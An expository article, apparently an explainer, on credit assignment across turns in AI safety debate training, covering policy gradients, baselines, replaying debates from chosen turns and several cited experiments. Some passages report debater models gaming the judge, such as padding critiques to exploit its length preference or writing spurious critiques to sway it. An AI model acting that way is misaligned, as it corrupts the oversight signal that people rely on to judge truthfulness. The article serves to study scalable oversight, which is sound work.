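# Learning from one final verdict: credit assignment across the turns of AI safety debates

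## Debate training and its single verdict

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AIs argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for a weak judge to supervise systems much stronger than itself.

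The argument for debate starts from what a person can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, but can only recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. Some tasks are harder still because the answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could be trained to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may the criticisms of those. A debate continues this sequence until a person knows enough to decide.

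### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads everything and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The model trains by self-play, taking both sides, so each debater's opponent improves as fast as it does.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday destination. The first debater answers Alaska, and the second answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion can flip with every statement. The game deliberately continues after the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may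 not yet have heard the fact that matters.

A debater also doesn't need to answer everything the opponent said. Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge that exposing one flawed argument is enough to win, even if the opponent made several others. The design depends on a single refutation being able to decide a whole debate.

### What the honesty claim covers

The case for the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They also hope that some version of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, can find an approximate equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters are about as capable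 as systems trained without safety measures.

Their mathematics bears on the first hope only. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its work stays manageable as the question $q$ gets longer. With $n$ alternating statements, the first debater can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1$$

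In other words, the first debater can make an opening statement, and then reply to whatever the opponent says at each turn, so that the judge says yes at the end. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems such a judge could solve alone.

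The judge $H$ runs once, on the finished debate. The formula has no term for an unfinished debate or for a debater who has yet to discover the good statements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a later version of the argument in which the winning strategy takes less computation. In this version, the debater on the correct side has a strategy that runs within a set time limit and secures a guaranteed expected payoff against any opponent, but the debater must still find that strategy.

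The experiment in the 2018 paper leaves the same gap, because its players were not trained. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly for 59.4% of images. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest player and a liar chose the six pixels, with the liar committed in advance to one false digit. The players picked pixels by tree search, with 10,000 trial continuations per move and full access to the judge, so the result describes near-optimal play.

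Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no theory predicting that self-play would settle stably on optimal play. They described one way it might fail, in which both debaters learn honesty and then forget how to point out lies, so that one can go back to lying and win for a while. Eight years later, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) could still object that earlier work had analysed the game and largely ignored the fact that debate is a training protocol.

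### One debate in four turns

Take a debate about a mathematics problem. A proposer offers a solution with a false step at line 7, which makes the final answer wrong, and a critic argues against it. The judge's confidence in the critic, meaning the probability the judge gives to the critic's being right, moves like this:

| Point in the debate | Judge's confidence in the critic | Change |
|---|---|---|
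| Before anyone has written | 0.5 | |
| Turn 1: proposer gives the solution | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Turn 2: critic names line 7 and shows the error | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Turn 3: proposer's rebuttal | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Turn 4: critic's closing statement | 0.9 | +0.3 |

Training pays out only the last number. The critic receives 0.9 and the proposer 0.1.

Real experiments use this kind of reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as a fixed judge. They sampled the judge eight times per debate and gave the proposer the fraction $r$ of votes in its favour and the critic $1-r$. Where the proposer also wrote a rebuttal, the rebuttal received the same reward as the solution. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a false step would not lose the proposer the debate if the answer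 was still right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also had the judge rule once, on a transcript of four speeches.

Researchers can measure the judge's opinion partway through a debate as a diagnostic. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for it after different statements, to check that debates settle down instead of swinging until the end. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) tracked the judge's probabilities over the course of its debates, also for diagnosis.

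The last column of the table cannot establish how much each turn contributed to the verdict. The critique in turn 2 may have contributed most, but the verdict might still have been 0.9 if the critic had wasted that turn and named line 7 in its closing statement. A refutation is decisive if the verdict would probably have gone the other way without it, so identifying one requires knowing something about debates that never took place.

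### From the verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. In a debate, the action $a_t$ is a turn and the state $s_t$ is the question plus the transcript so far. A model writes each turn token by token, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many implementations treat a complete message as one action.

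A **policy gradient** method adjusts the model in proportion to

$$\sum_t R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor after $R$ is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make turn $a_t$ more likely. $R$ sets how far to move and whether to make the turn more or less likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, $R$ is the reward for the whole episode, so the factor for every action is multiplied by the same number. The critic's update therefore pushes towards both the critique and the closing statement, each with a weight of 0.9. The proposer's reward of 0.1 gives it a small push towards repeating the false proof.

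That last effect is a nuisance, and a **baseline** removes it. One subtracts the reward expected before the action, which leaves

$$R - b(s_t)$$

Subtracting the baseline does not bias the update, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows. The extra term, averaged over the possible actions, is $b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The subtraction does change the noise in the update, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends the expected reward for the prompt as the baseline that minimizes it.

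With a baseline of 0.5 for every turn, the critic's two turns each get +0.4 and the proposer's two turns each get −0.4. The rebuttal lowered the judge's confidence in the critic from 0.8 to 0.6, but it gets the same penalty as the solution with the false step.

A baseline that depends on the transcript so far can do better, because it asks a fairer question of each turn. The quantity it aims at is the **advantage**,

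$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected verdict if the debater makes this turn and both sides then carry on as usual, and $V$ is the expected verdict averaged over all the turns the debater might have made at that point. Suppose, as an invented example, that the critic names line 7 in half its attempts, and that its average verdict is 0.85 when it does and 0.55 when it does not. Then $V$ is 0.70, and naming line 7 has an advantage of 0.15. If the critic named line 7 every time, $V$ would rise to 0.85 and the advantage would fall to zero, although the judge's confidence would still rise from 0.3 to 0.8 each time. The two measures can differ because the advantage compares a turn with the debater's other options by the expected final verdict, while the change in confidence reflects only the judge's opinion partway through the debate.

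**Credit assignment** is the general problem behind all this. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. They write any measure of influence as a function

$$K(\text{context}, \text{action}, \text{goal}) = \text{influence}$$

For a debate, the context is the transcript so far, the action is a turn and the goal is a favourable verdict. The advantage is one of several choices of $K$. Their introductory example is a tiny decision problem in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward. An agent that reaches it has behaved optimally throughout, but its later moves made no difference, and this cannot be inferred from its success alone. Irving and colleagues similarly observed that an amateur can easily see who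 won a game of Go but will struggle to identify the mistakes, even with the whole game laid out.

REINFORCE can still learn the right thing from enough debates. An empty closing statement appears about as often in defeats as in victories, while naming a real error appears mostly in victories, so the average update favors naming the error. But this can take many debates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the policy gradient as easy to write down and hard to estimate with low variance, and a debate that yields one number for four long messages is a good example.

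### Three reasons a refutation goes unlearned

If a critic in training does not get better at naming false steps, poor credit assignment is only one suspect.

The critic may never name an error. Policy gradients can reinforce only what the model has written. If the critic finds the error in line 7 once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 critiques will contain no such attempt about 94% of the time, and dividing the reward differently among the turns of those critiques cannot reinforce finding it. The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to point out lies, would cause the same problem, as would a lack of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found on code and logic problems that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic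 below that level probably has few sound refutations to offer.

The judge may also fail to reward the critic for naming line 7. Kenton and colleagues found that a model could learn to write convincing critiques with the help of ground-truth labels, but only slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy and too resistant to changing its verdict. Elasky and colleagues report that most of the benefit at test time came from the critic's opening stance, while rebuttals did not change the quality of the verdict. If a turn does not change the expected verdict, its advantage is zero, so a method that assigns it zero credit is working correctly, and better credit assignment cannot fix the judge's failure to respond.

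A judge can also be too easy to persuade. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without word limits, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length, writing much longer critiques and winning on almost every problem. A critic that wins whatever it writes has a baseline close to 1, so a true refutation earns it hardly more credit than padding. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, though Kenton and colleagues concede that these sometimes leave the critic too little room to make its point clear.

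Credit assignment can address only the remaining possibility. The critic points to line 7, persuades the judge and wins, and the update rewards the critique and the closing statement equally. If the closing statement was bluster, the update reinforces bluster as much as finding errors, and only further debates, each of which must be written and judged, will undo that. Researchers can accept the noise and give every turn the final verdict, replay the debate from a chosen turn to see what else might have happened, or ask the judge to score each turn.

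All three failures leave the critic's rate of naming false steps flat, but the training records can distinguish them. If the sampled critiques contain no true refutations, the critic is not finding any. If they contain some, but critics who refute win no more often than critics who do not on the same flawed solutions, the judge is at fault. The way training divides the credit is the suspected cause only if refutations are present and win more often, yet the critic still does not produce more of them.

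## The case for rewarding only the final verdict

The simplest way to assign credit is to give every turn a debater wrote the same final reward. This is crude, but it has a good defence because the argument that debate encourages honesty assumes debaters aim only to win. Irving and colleagues define the game so that each debater maximises its probability of winning, and the honest equilibria they hope for are equilibria of that game. If training also rewards individual turns, the debaters are usually playing a different game, which would need its own argument for honesty.

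The holiday debate shows the danger of rewarding each turn. The judge preferred Bali until the first debater mentioned the passport. If training had rewarded each statement according to the judge's view at that moment, the second debater would have received some reward for an answer that looked good only because the judge had not heard the objection. With a final verdict, the second debater benefits from suggesting Bali only if it can also answer the passport objection. Some turn rewards cancel out over a complete debate and leave the game unchanged, but a designer has to choose them for that property.

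Irving and colleagues also cite a precedent in AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. They describe it as a debater judged by the rules of Go. AlphaZero generalised an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned solely by reinforcement learning from self-play, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

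This history supports using the final result as the reward more strongly than it supports giving every move equal credit. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero chose its moves with a tree search, and its network learned to predict both those choices and the winner. The search compared alternative moves from the same position, which a policy gradient alone does not do. The rules of Go also determine the winner, whereas a debate judge can be persuaded to choose the wrong side.

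### One number for every turn

The update follows from a short calculation. Let $\tau$ be a finished transcript and $R(\tau)$ the critic's reward for it. Let $C$ be the set of turns the critic wrote, which in the four-turn example means turns 2 and 4. Hold the proposer's policy $\mu$ fixed for the moment. The probability of the transcript is then

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t \in C} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t \notin C} \mu(a_t \mid s_t)$$

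and the critic's expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t \in C} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per turn. The proposer's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. The judge enters only through the number $R(\tau)$, so the calculation works for any judge, including a human whose reasoning nobody can write down. Subtracting the critic's average reward $b$ leaves

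$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \big(R(\tau) - b\big) \sum_{t \in C} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Nothing in the bracket $R(\tau) - b$ depends on $t$, so every turn the critic wrote gets the same advantage.

In a single debate, every turn gets the same multiplier, which is usually not right for all of them. But averaged over all the ways the debate might continue after a given turn, the reward is $Q(s_t, a_t)$, by the definition of $Q$, so that turn's average multiplier is $Q(s_t, a_t) - b$. Replacing $b$ with $V(s_t)$ doesn't change the average update, since neither baseline biases it. Over many debates, the average update is therefore the same as if each turn had been multiplied by its own true advantage, without anyone having to calculate it.

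*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the policy gradient unbiased in this sense. The guarantee covers only the direction that improves the critic's reward against its present opponent and judge. If that judge is easily fooled, following the gradient may well teach the critic to fool it. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that two debaters who both follow their gradients will reach an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues explain that large updates can destabilise training, so in practice engineers optimise a substitute objective that matches the policy gradient only for very small steps.

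### Filler that rides along with the refutation

In the four-turn debate, the critic's closing statement gets the same +0.4 as its refutation, even if the closing statement only declares the proof hopeless and adds no reason.

That undeserved credit disappears on average. In the earlier invented figures, the critic names line 7 half the time. Its verdict averages 0.15 above the baseline when it does and 0.15 below when it misses the error. Suppose also that half its closing statements are bluster, and that bluster doesn't influence the judge.

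| Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Share of debates | Average advantage given to both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names line 7 | Bluster | 25% | +0.15 |
| Names line 7 | Plain summary | 25% | +0.15 |
| Misses the error | Bluster | 25% | −0.15 |
| Misses the error | Plain summary | 25% | −0.15 |

Naming line 7 always appears with +0.15. Bluster appears with +0.15 as often as with −0.15, so its average is zero.

Rewarding only the final verdict does not, on average, teach a critic to bluster more, even if it blusters mainly when it has found something and so mostly in debates that went well. After a refutation, every possible closing statement gets +0.15, but their probabilities must still add up to one, so they cannot all rise. Training pushes the common closing up more often and the rare ones harder when they do appear, and on average these pushes cancel exactly. A single batch can still shift the critic's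 behavior by chance. If the critic happened to bluster in most of the victories sampled, it will bluster a little more next time.

### How the noise grows with the number of turns

How many debates the averaging takes depends on how many turns share the verdict. Write $g_k$ for the gradient term of the critic's $k$-th turn and $A$ for the shared advantage. With $K$ turns by the critic, one debate contributes

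$$A\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_K)$$

Suppose one of these turns decides the verdict and the others are filler. The filler terms average to zero, but each adds its own random push. If $A$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and each $g_k$ has a typical squared length $G$, the filler contributes a variance of about

$$(K-1)\,\sigma^2 G$$

The variances add because each $g_k$ averages zero whatever came before it and the filler has no effect on $A$. The useful part of the update, which comes from the decisive turn, stays the same size.

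So the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. To keep the same precision, training needs about twice as many debates when the critic has two turns instead of one, and about thirty times as many when it has thirty. Because one model writes all the turns, the noise from filler turns also affects the weights that produce the refutation.

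For short debates this is a small drawback, and there is some evidence that it can be manageable in longer tasks too. Xu and colleagues trained single agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, two text environments where a task can take more than 30 turns and the only reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end. On ScienceWorld tasks like those in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with **GRPO** reached 93.8% success on one measure and 81.6% on another. GRPO samples a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward as a baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO, an older method that normally learns a separate estimate of the baseline, reached 64.6% and 38.4% on the same measures.

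Xu and colleagues then raised the PPO result to 100% or 96.8% without adding any reward for individual turns. They changed how training controlled the randomness of the model's choices, which had been swinging between too high and too low. Someone who saw only the poor first result might have blamed the single reward at the end. The improved result shows that sparse rewards can work over many turns, but these agents had no opponent and no judge to persuade, so the same may or may not hold in debates.

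### A refutation that appears once in a hundred debates

Noise is a smaller worry than rarity. Suppose the critic finds the error in line 7 in 1% of its attempts, and that training samples 8 debates on each question. The chance that a group contains at least one refutation is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

About 92% of groups contain none and so cannot reinforce it.

A group with one refutation can be very informative. If the refuting critic wins with a reward of 1 and the other seven lose with 0, the average reward is 1/8. Subtracting this average gives the refuting critic +7/8 and each of the others −1/8. The closing statement in the winning debate also gets +7/8.

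When all eight verdicts agree, the average equals every reward, so all the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. This happens whether the judge rejects all eight critiques or accepts all eight, including seven bad ones. Disagreement isn't necessarily useful either. If the judge sides with the critic 30% of the time when there is no refutation, only about 6% of the groups without refutations are unanimous, and the other 94% produce updates that don't distinguish finding the error from missing it. Averaging judge votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces this noise but also makes exact agreement rarer, so small accidental differences still affect training.

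Would finer credit assignment solve the problem? Only part of it. Treat the critic's choice as yes or no: it names the error with probability $p$, and doing so raises the expected verdict by $\Delta$. Let a single adjustable number $z$ set that probability through a logistic curve. The exact gradient is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\Delta$$

With $\Delta = 0.3$, this is 0.075 when the critic names the error half the time and about 0.003, or 25 times smaller, when it does so 1% of the time. The formula already assumes that we know exactly what the refutation was worth, so better credit assignment can remove the noise around this signal, but the signal stays small until the critic names the error more often. A defender of the final verdict can fairly say that much of the slow learning blamed on it would happen however the credit was divided.

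### A separate baseline for each side

The baseline matters more when one model plays both sides. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. The same weights played both roles, with a different prompt for each. At the end of a game, the winner received 1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw. There were no rewards during the game, and all of a player's moves received the same advantage.

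Liu and colleagues point out that such rewards have high variance, particularly when the opponent keeps changing. Some roles also win more than others, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. They therefore kept a running average for each game $G$ and role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes.

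The same problem would arise in a debate where critics average 0.7 and proposers 0.3. A common baseline of 0.5 would add 0.2 for critics and subtract 0.2 for proposers, whatever they wrote. These offsets cancel over enough debates, but until then they add noise to every turn.

In SPIRAL, without the role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. So a failure that looks like evidence against equal credit may come from a badly chosen baseline, which is much easier to fix. However, the test scores measure how well skills from the games carried over to other problems, not whether training credited the right moves.

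### From single arguments to full debates

Anthropic's 2023 debate training did not need to divide credit across turns, because each debater made only one argument. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) explains that models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to debate over several rounds. In the new runs, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for different answers to a reading question without seeing each other's arguments. The judge could see only the parts of the passage that the debaters quoted.

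The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities). It came only at the end, but it was not quite the probability of winning, so it was not the same as the reward in the honesty argument. Raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 90% increases the reward by about 2.2, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases the reward by about 2.4. A debater trained this way can therefore gain more by making a nearly certain judge more certain than by winning over an undecided one.

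The debaters did get better at winning, by about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, according to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same project. In runs that also trained the judge on the correct answers, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed near 67% despite similar training. Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy, so the judge's improvement may have come mostly from its own training.

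Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) tested the final verdict more directly by training debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. In their propose-critique-decide debates, a proposer gives a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. A longer version adds a rebuttal and a final response from the critic, so it has the same four turns as the example in line 7. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

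Each training step used 64 questions with 8 debates on each, or 512 debates. Wells and colleagues computed advantages separately for each role, by subtracting the average proposer reward in a group from each proposer's reward and doing the same for critics. If the critic produced a true refutation in 1% of debates, a step would contain about five, and a run of 100 steps about 500. They estimated that such a run costs roughly $250. Training at this scale could therefore reinforce even rare refutations, provided that the judge responds to them.

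The critic's baseline has a weakness, though. The eight debates in a group share a question, but each has its own proposed solution. Suppose two solutions are wrong and the judge rules correctly on all eight. The two critics who faced wrong solutions get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, even if all eight wrote equally good critiques. This does not bias the update, but much of the critic's reward depends on which solution it faced.

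Wells and colleagues compared the debates with two kinds of training that had no critic. In consultancy, a single model argues for its answer and is rewarded according to the judge's opinion. The other kind bases the reward on the known correct answers. They expected consultancy to do worst and training on the correct answers to do best, with debate in between. The accuracy of proposed solutions on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, the accuracy curves for both debate formats lay between the other two, as predicted. With Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, the curves were nearly the same, probably because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

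These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already largely mastered MATH, and they think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to work within that tight limit. Accuracy also kept rising while the critic learned to sway the judge with harsh and spurious critiques, so the proposer's progress is not evidence that the critic was learning to refute.

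The critic may not need to learn anything. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling several arguments and keeping the most successful ones. On coding, puzzle and formal proof tasks, optimising the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as optimising both. Kenton and colleagues, who did update the model's weights, reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic. If Gould and colleagues are right, rewarding only the final verdict could keep improving proposals for a long time, even if the critic never learned which of its turns had won.

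## The case for replaying a debate from each turn

A trainer can measure what a single turn contributed, even when the final verdict is the only reward, by rerunning the debate from that turn. The trainer keeps the transcript of the earlier turns, samples several alternatives for the turn in question, has the debaters finish the debate from each one, and compares the verdicts. The earlier turns are identical, so any difference between the verdicts comes from the turn itself or from chance.

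The judge still reads only finished debates, and both debaters still gain only by winning, so the argument for honesty applies as before.

### Eight critiques of one solution

Take the solution with the false step at line 7 again, and suppose the critic writes eight different critiques of it. Two of them name line 7, and the critic goes on to win with probability 0.9. The other six miss the error, and the critic wins with probability 0.4. These figures are invented. The average is

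$$\frac{2 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.4}{8} = 0.525$$

so each critique that names line 7 has an advantage of +0.375 and each of the others −0.125.

The 0.4 average includes wins by critics who missed the error in turn 2 but found it in their closing statement. The advantage therefore measures how much naming line 7 in turn 2 raised the critic's chance of winning above that average. The refutation was decisive because the critic would probably have lost without it.

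To replay the closing statement instead, the trainer keeps one of the good critiques and the proposer's rebuttal, and samples eight closings. If bluster doesn't influence the judge, all eight debates end near 0.9, so each closing's advantage over the average is about zero. Bluster therefore gets almost no undeserved credit, which leaves little for further debates to cancel.

Replaying also fixes the weak baseline in the experiments by Wells and colleagues, where each critic faced a different solution. When all eight critics face the same solution, its quality raises or lowers all eight verdicts together, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

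Replaying a debate doesn't help when refutations are rare, because eight critiques of one solution are no more likely to include a refutation than eight separate debates are.

### What a fair replay needs

Most reinforcement learning cannot return to an earlier state and try again. A robot that has knocked over a glass, for example, can't go back to the moment before. Going back is easier with text, because a model can be given the partial text and continue from there. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this to sample new continuations from any point in a model's mathematical reasoning. They took the idea from the "vine" variant of TRPO, an older algorithm. That variant worked only in environments that could return to an intermediate state.

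Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trace Is the State* when such a replay is exact. They studied teams of language models that cooperate on mathematics problems, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on cooperation. The record must contain everything that affects what happens next. If a random element is missing, the trainer can sample it again, though this adds noise. If the record lacks something the trainer can neither restore nor resample, the replay is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

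A debate between language models can meet this condition. The debaters trained by Kenton and colleagues reason privately before each turn, but the prompt for the proposer's rebuttal contains only the question and the public transcript, so the proposer reasons afresh. If a debater carried private notes from one turn to the next, those notes would have to be restored too. The condition is harder to meet with human judges, because someone who has read one version of a debate can't forget it before reading the next seven, and using a different judge for each version would add noise from the differences between people.

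With $n$ alternatives and $c$ continuations of each, Chen and colleagues estimate the worth of alternative $j$ as its average reward, and compare it with the average of the others:

$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k$$

Leaving each alternative out of its own baseline changes the advantages in the example to about +0.43 and −0.14. Both are 8/7 times the earlier figures, so the ranking stays the same. The estimate is unbiased if the alternatives come independently from the current policy, the continuations are independent, and the trainer fixes their number in advance.

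Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. If one continuation's reward has variance $\sigma^2$, and $B = nc$ is the total number of continuations at this turn, the variance of the estimated advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

Chen and colleagues measured noise within 9% of this formula over a range of settings. If the judge returns only win or loss, a critique that wins 40% of the time has $\sigma^2 = 0.24$. With eight critiques and one continuation of each, the standard deviation of the estimated advantage is about 0.52, which is larger than the 0.43 that the estimate is supposed to detect. With four continuations of each critique, the standard deviation falls to 0.26.

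Another way to reduce the noise is to reuse the same random draws for every alternative, so that no critique looks better merely because of luck later in its debate. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this old idea from simulation to credit assignment in language models. The method may help less in debates, where a different critique can change the rebuttal from its first word.

Two shortcuts resemble replaying but measure something else. One is to delete the turn and see how the debate goes without it. Chen and colleagues show that deletion changes what later speakers read, and so shifts the credit of every alternative at that turn by the same amount, however many continuations the trainer runs. A policy gradient can tolerate this shift because it acts like a badly chosen baseline. But the shift differs between turns, so deletion is a poor way to find which turn mattered most.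 The other shortcut is to have a language model imagine the replay. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes HCAPO, in which a model looks back over a finished attempt and writes alternative continuations for each turn. In a debate, the credit would then depend on one model's guess about how the others would have argued.

### Two speeches at every turn

Arnesen and colleagues used replays to train debaters on reading comprehension. Each question was about a short story that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then wrote a second turn after reading both openings.

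The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, first trained to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts, so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

They collected the training data in a small tree:

1. They chose one debater as the target. It wrote two openings, and its opponent wrote one.
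2. This gave two versions of the first round. In each version, the target wrote two second turns and the opponent wrote one.
3. The judge read the four finished debates and gave its confidence in the target's side for each.
4. A second turn received the confidence from its own debate. An opening received the average from the two debates that grew out of it.

Suppose the first opening leads to verdicts of 0.8 and 0.6, and the second to 0.5 and 0.3. Averaging these verdicts gives the openings values of 0.7 and 0.4. The tree yields three pairs to compare: the two openings, the two second turns that followed the first opening, and the two that followed the second.

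The training method was a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Standard DPO uses only which answer is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer turn $y_0$ to turn $y_1$:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

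Here $r$ is the estimated worth of a turn, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ was 7. The model's own preference comes from how much training has raised the probability of each turn relative to a frozen reference copy:

$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)$$

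In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, including the transcript so far, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Training brings the second probability closer to the first, with a small extra term that makes the better turn more likely.

The target is 0.89 for the two openings worth 0.7 and 0.4. It is 0.52, close to indifference, for two turns worth 0.51 and 0.50. Standard DPO would treat both pairs as equally clear wins, whereas the graded target gives little credit to turns that hardly affect the verdict.

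Each of the two iterations added 7,512 pairs, three from each tree, with one tree for each side of 1,252 questions. According to ratings from a round-robin tournament between versions of the model, the final version won 67% of its debates, while the version before this training won 31%. When the two met directly, the final version won 82.5%.

On 433 questions held back from training, the judge also chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often when it read debates by the final model than when it read debates by the earlier one. The judge had not changed, and training had not rewarded the debaters for making it accurate. Training models to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve its accuracy.

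These results show that replay data can train better debaters, but not how much the replays contributed. Arnesen and colleagues compared several ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Two versions, based on the logit and the logarithm of the confidence, beat a standard DPO model in 71% and 67% of debates, and lost narrowly to the version that used the confidence directly. So the size of the difference between verdicts was useful information. But they did not train a debater by giving both of its turns the verdict of one unbranched debate. They also found little evidence that refutations affected the judge's decisions, so the gain may have come from better openings.

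### One turn picked at random

Kenton and colleagues found a way to replay debates without growing a tree. For each training question, they proceeded as follows:

1. They picked one turn at random, with equal chances for every turn.
2. The debaters wrote each earlier turn once.
3. At the chosen turn, the model wrote several independent responses.
4. The debaters played each response to the end, writing each later turn once.
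5. The judge voted eight times on each finished debate, and the average became the reward.
6. Only the responses at the chosen turn contributed to the update. The earlier turns served as fixed context.

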